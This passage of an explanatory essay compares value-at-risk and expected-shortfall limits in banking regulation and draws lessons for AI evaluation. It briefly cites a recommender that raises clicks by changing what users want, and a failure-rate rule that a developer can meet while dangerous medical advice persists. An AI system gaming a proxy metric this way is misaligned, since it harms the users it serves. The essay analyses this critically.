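| No limit | $111 | $73 | $50 |
| Value-at-risk limit | $105 | $90 | $47 |
| Limit on expected loss | $104 | $90 | $70 |
| Must always have $90 | $104 | $90 | $90 |

The value-at-risk limit cuts the chance of finishing below $90 from 20% to 1%, as intended. But the investor pays for the extra protection in bad years partly by having less money in the terrible year. Basak and Shapiro prove that this pattern holds generally in their model, where the investor insures against moderate losses and leaves only the worst outcomes, with a total probability of α, uninsured. Near the deadline, if it is still uncertain whether wealth will reach the floor, the investor may also hold more stocks than someone without a limit.

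They propose limiting expected losses instead. In the third row of the table, this limit caps the price of covering all shortfalls below $90 at 40 cents, which forces the investor to insure against part of the loss in the terrible year. In many of their realistic scenarios, losses in the worst states were two to ten times as large under the value-at-risk limit as under this one.

Across the same scenarios, losses in the worst states were only 1–10% larger with the value-at-risk limit than with no limit. The bigger failure is that the limit appeared to control risk but left those losses almost unchanged.

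These results all come from a model in which the investor can trade continuously and buy cover against any outcome. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that when prices can jump suddenly, the investor moves closer to insuring against everything, which reduces the problem. Basak and Shapiro suggest their result may help explain some large losses at banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they don't test this on those firms' portfolios.

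### Expected shortfall

In May 2012 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond the threshold. Under this measure A scores $3 million and B scores $8.25 million, so B now looks riskier than A. According to the commentary *Basel Committee's fundamental review of the trading book*, the review behind the proposal had concluded that weaknesses in the old rules left banks with far too little capital behind their trading before the financial crisis. The Committee later adopted the change to ensure "a more prudent capture of 'tail risk'", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk*.

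Expected shortfall is still an average, so it is the same for B and C, although B's worst day is seven times as costly. If a loss of $60 million would bankrupt the firm and a loss of $8.25 million would not, that difference matters more than the average.

Expected shortfall is also hard to estimate. B has a $60 million loss once in 1,000 days, so there is a 78% chance that a year of 250 trading days will include no such loss. B's measured shortfall would then be $2.5 million, and B would look safer than A. *Fundamental review of the trading book*, a collection of trade press coverage, mentions banks that feared they had too little data to use the measure safely. *In-depth introduction* reports that regulators also planned to keep checking banks' models against value at risk. That check only counts the days on which losses exceeded the threshold, so it would not reveal the size of B's rare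 loss.

### Which lessons apply to AI

A developer could apply ACCORD's method by randomly assigning users to more and less heavily optimised versions of a model and comparing what happens to them. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had a comparison group, but it relied on clicks and usage, which are proxies for benefit to users, as HbA1c was for patients' health in ACCORD.

The causal failure applies less widely to AI. Training a language model against a fixed reward model has no equivalent of a drug that improves a patient's test result while harming the patient. The medical cases are closer to AI systems that act on what they measure, such as a recommender that raises clicks by changing what its users want.

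Any rule that limits only how often a system fails has the same weakness as value at risk. Suppose that 3% of a chatbot's answers are rude and 0.5% give dangerous medical advice, and the developer must get failures below 1%. Removing the rude answers is enough to pass. If the medical errors are harder to fix, the rule gives the developer no reason to work on them.

Basak and Shapiro's stronger result, that the limit makes the worst losses larger, is harder to apply to AI. Their investor knows the probability and price of every outcome and deliberately leaves the worst ones uninsured. An AI developer lacks this information, and fixing rude answers need not make medical advice worse.

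Expected shortfall would be harder to apply to AI than to banking because it requires a measure of how bad each failure was. A bank can usually calculate its daily loss in dollars, but an AI developer may never learn that somebody followed a model's dangerous advice.
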